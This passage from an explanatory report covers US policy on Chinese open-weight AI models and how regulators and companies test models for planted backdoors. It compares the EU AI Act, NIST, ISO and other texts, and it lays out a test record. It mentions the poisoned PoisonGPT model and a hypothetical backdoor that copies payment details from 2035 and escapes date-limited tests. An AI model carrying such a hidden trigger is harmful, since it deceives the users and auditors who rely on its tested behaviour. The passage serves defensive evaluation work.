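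The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones, including an American open-weight program, a standard for recording where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models and other components inside a product. The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of government systems and contractors' work for the government, with few exceptions, and out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure.

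Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, supported the report and told Smalley that companies will always put cost ahead of security. The three companies didn't immediately respond to Smalley. The published objections, such as Olejnik's and Heim's to the Booz Allen study, concern the coding research rather than the report.

Restricting models by country of origin can also let tampered models through and exclude models that pass every test. PoisonGPT, the model with the false fact about the moon landing, was a copy of a model from EleutherAI, which isn't Chinese, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped it. Supporters of such bans can reply that no test can rule out a planted backdoor, so an agency with highly sensitive data has to consider who trained the model and what pressure a government could put on them. That argument is reasonable for military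 systems but weaker for a company that summarizes support calls on its own servers.

The recommendations don't bind anyone. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes US policy as a mix of procurement limits, technical defenses and support for domestic models, with no general ban. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* carries a Reuters report that the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A buyer could use that disclosure to identify which base model to obtain for a comparison, if the supplier named it correctly.

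The chairmen's report also draws on a 2026 advisory about distillation (training one model on another's outputs), in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission. The accusation concerns how the developers built their models, not whether a buyer's tests would find a backdoor.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Legally binding? | Planted behavior | Supplier's own tests | Pass criteria |
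|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 | Names data and model poisoning | Can help, but the system's provider must test too | The provider sets thresholds in advance |
| US bank guidance | No, and it excludes generative AI | Doesn't mention it | One source of evidence; the bank or an outside party validates | The bank sets them |
| NIST framework and profile | No | Names backdoors and data poisoning | Reassess after fine-tuning or for a new use | Depend on the organization's tolerance for risk |
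| UK code and ETSI standard | No | Names data poisoning | Rerun the evaluations | No fixed score |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but auditors can certify compliance | Left to the company's risk assessment | The company decides how to check suppliers | The company sets them |
| Singapore's 2024 review | No | Concentrates on robustness, stability and bias | Add tests where information is missing | The bank sets them |

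Naming backdoors makes them harder for a company to overlook, but none of the texts requires proof that a model is free of them. Regulators could hardly require such proof, since no known test provides it, but they could reasonably ask which conditions a company varied in testing, which scanners it ran and what it did with any suspicious result.

Supplier results are often missing. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result that matched a specific model, and only nine had one by the launch date. The companies may have run private tests, but a buyer can't check those.

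The lack of fixed pass marks makes some sense, because a joke generator and a payment assistant need different limits. But it also lets a company choose an easy test. If the invoicing company accepts a leak rate of up to 1%, it can pass a model with 95% confidence after 299 prompts without a leak. Over 50,000 conversations, a model at that limit would leak about 500 times. The company could therefore meet a requirement to set a threshold in advance and still adopt a model its customers wouldn't want. Under the EU Act, an authority could object that the threshold wasn't appropriate for the system's purpose, but it would have no numerical limit to cite.

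### A compliant test record

For high-risk systems, the EU Act requires technical documentation that describes how the provider used or changed third-party models and what data and metrics it used for testing, and that includes test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. The other texts call for less detail, so a record that meets the EU's requirements and adds a supplier assessment and an independent review would cover most of their expectations for testing.

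The invoicing company's record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Contents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | File hashes, the named base model and a comparison of weights | Whether the volunteers described their training data honestly |
| Supplier's evidence | The laboratory's published safety results, with the version they cover | Whether those results hold after fine-tuning and quantization |
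| Test plan | Prompts, grading method and limits, dated before the first run | Whether the limits are strict enough |
| Setup | Chat template, system prompt, settings, serving software and hardware | How the model behaves after a change to any of them |
| Ordinary tests | Every answer, with the error rate of any AI judge; for example, no leaks in 1,000 tests | Leaks on kinds of request that the sample didn't include |
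| Red-team pass | The attacks, the number of tries and every success | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
| Search for hidden behavior | The conditions and candidate triggers tried, and the follow-up to each lead | Triggers that nobody tried |
| Approval | The reviewer's name, known weaknesses, controls and retest date | Whether the reviewer judged the evidence correctly |

An auditor can use this record to check that the company did the work, and can repeat most of it. That makes it much harder to invent results or loosen a limit after a bad score. But suppose the volunteers had also made a second version of the candidate, with a backdoor that starts to copy payment details in 2035. The company's plan varies the date only over the next 60 months, so both versions could pass every test of the model's answers. Their hashes and weights would differ, but the company would have only one version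 and couldn't tell from its hash or weights which one it was. The record for either version would be complete and accurate, and would meet the same standards.

If somebody discovers the trigger later, a company with good records can look up which of its products used that exact file, load the saved version with the same template and settings, and find out within an hour whether the model responds to the trigger.
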